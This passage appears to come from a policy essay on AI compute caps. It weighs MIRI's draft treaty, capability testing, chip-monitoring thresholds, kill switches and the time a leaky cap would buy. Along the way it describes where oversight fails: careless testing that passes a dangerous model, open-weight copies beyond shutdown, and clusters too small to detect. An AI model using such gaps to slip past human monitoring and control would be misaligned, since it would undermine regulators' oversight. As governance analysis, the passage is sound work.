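Harnesses pose another problem. The draft's definition of training methods excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged, such as prompting, although its commentary says the ban should also cover better ways of running models. The StateAct harness made a 31B model far better at long desktop jobs without any training. A ban on such improvements would have to cover a lot of ordinary programming.

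### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could test models directly for the abilities they worry about. MIRI would prefer this in principle, but objects that a model can be tested only after it has been trained, when it may be too late to contain. Ord notes that the AI Act already lets EU officials classify a model by its abilities, while SB 53 would need to be amended to allow this.

Tests would catch small agents that no compute threshold catches, such as gpt-oss-20b, but the results depend heavily on how careful the tester is. A regulator who tested gpt-oss-120b without the tools it had learned to use, as the official SWE-bench ranking did, could have passed a model that should have failed.

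Even a careful test covers only the model as it is on the day of the test. Qwen3-4B would have passed as harmless before other people trained it into a working agent. Testers could try this kind of training themselves before a release, but they would have to guess how much the methods will improve.

A bad result comes too late if it arrives after an open-weight model is released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the emergency shutdown in the July bill. The shutdown works for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

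### Controlling the chips

Nobody can check compliance with a cap without some control of hardware. Under MIRI's draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and memory, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory.

The limit of 16 is consistent with the other numbers in the plan. Running continuously, with realistic efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴. They would take about seven months to train a model like gpt-oss-20b. Doing so without approval would be illegal, but the largest group of chips allowed without monitoring could do it.

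If the requirement falls threefold a year, then a year later the same result would take less than three months. To keep the original margin, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years. MIRI expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. It also says monitoring people's home computers would be morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

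Mechanisms built into chips could one day enforce the rules. The draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to make them secure enough to withstand a government that wants to cheat secretly, and inspectors would have to visit in person until then.

Limits on how fast a model can run would not restrict small agents. A 27B model that writes 20 tokens a second does about 10¹² operations per second, and Aguirre's limit is about a hundred million times higher. He is targeting systems that use a huge number of chips to think much faster than people.

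### What a leaky cap still buys

The better case for a cap is that it would reduce risk compared with having no cap, even though it won't stop every dangerous system. Aguirre writes on Keep the Future Human that a hard limit might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, but could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. MIRI wants a pause lasting decades, but says that even about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

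Without a cap, an ability gets closer both because the compute needed to train it falls and because the largest training runs grow. Ord cites an estimate that the compute for pre-training language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, though he thinks growth has slowed since. If the largest runs use 10²⁶ operations and still grow at that rate, while the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁷ operations today would arrive in about 10 months. With a cap of 10²⁴ operations, it would take 6.3 years, a delay of almost five and a half years. If the requirement instead halved every 3.5 months, the cap would still delay the ability by more than two years.

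By the same calculation, a cap as high as 10²⁷ would not delay that ability.

The time gained from a compute cap would be more useful if security teams used it to repair software with the help of existing models and researchers used it to work on making AI systems safe. Small agents would keep improving in the meantime, so defenders would face better attackers. But defenders would have some idea of what to expect, because the best models on the market would be only moderately better than the ones they already had.

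This delay does not apply to abilities that public models already have. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight, and its draft has no provision for withdrawing them.

A cap in only one country would gain much less time. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The delay might be even shorter for small agents, since Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B in China and a French company turned another Alibaba model into Holo3.
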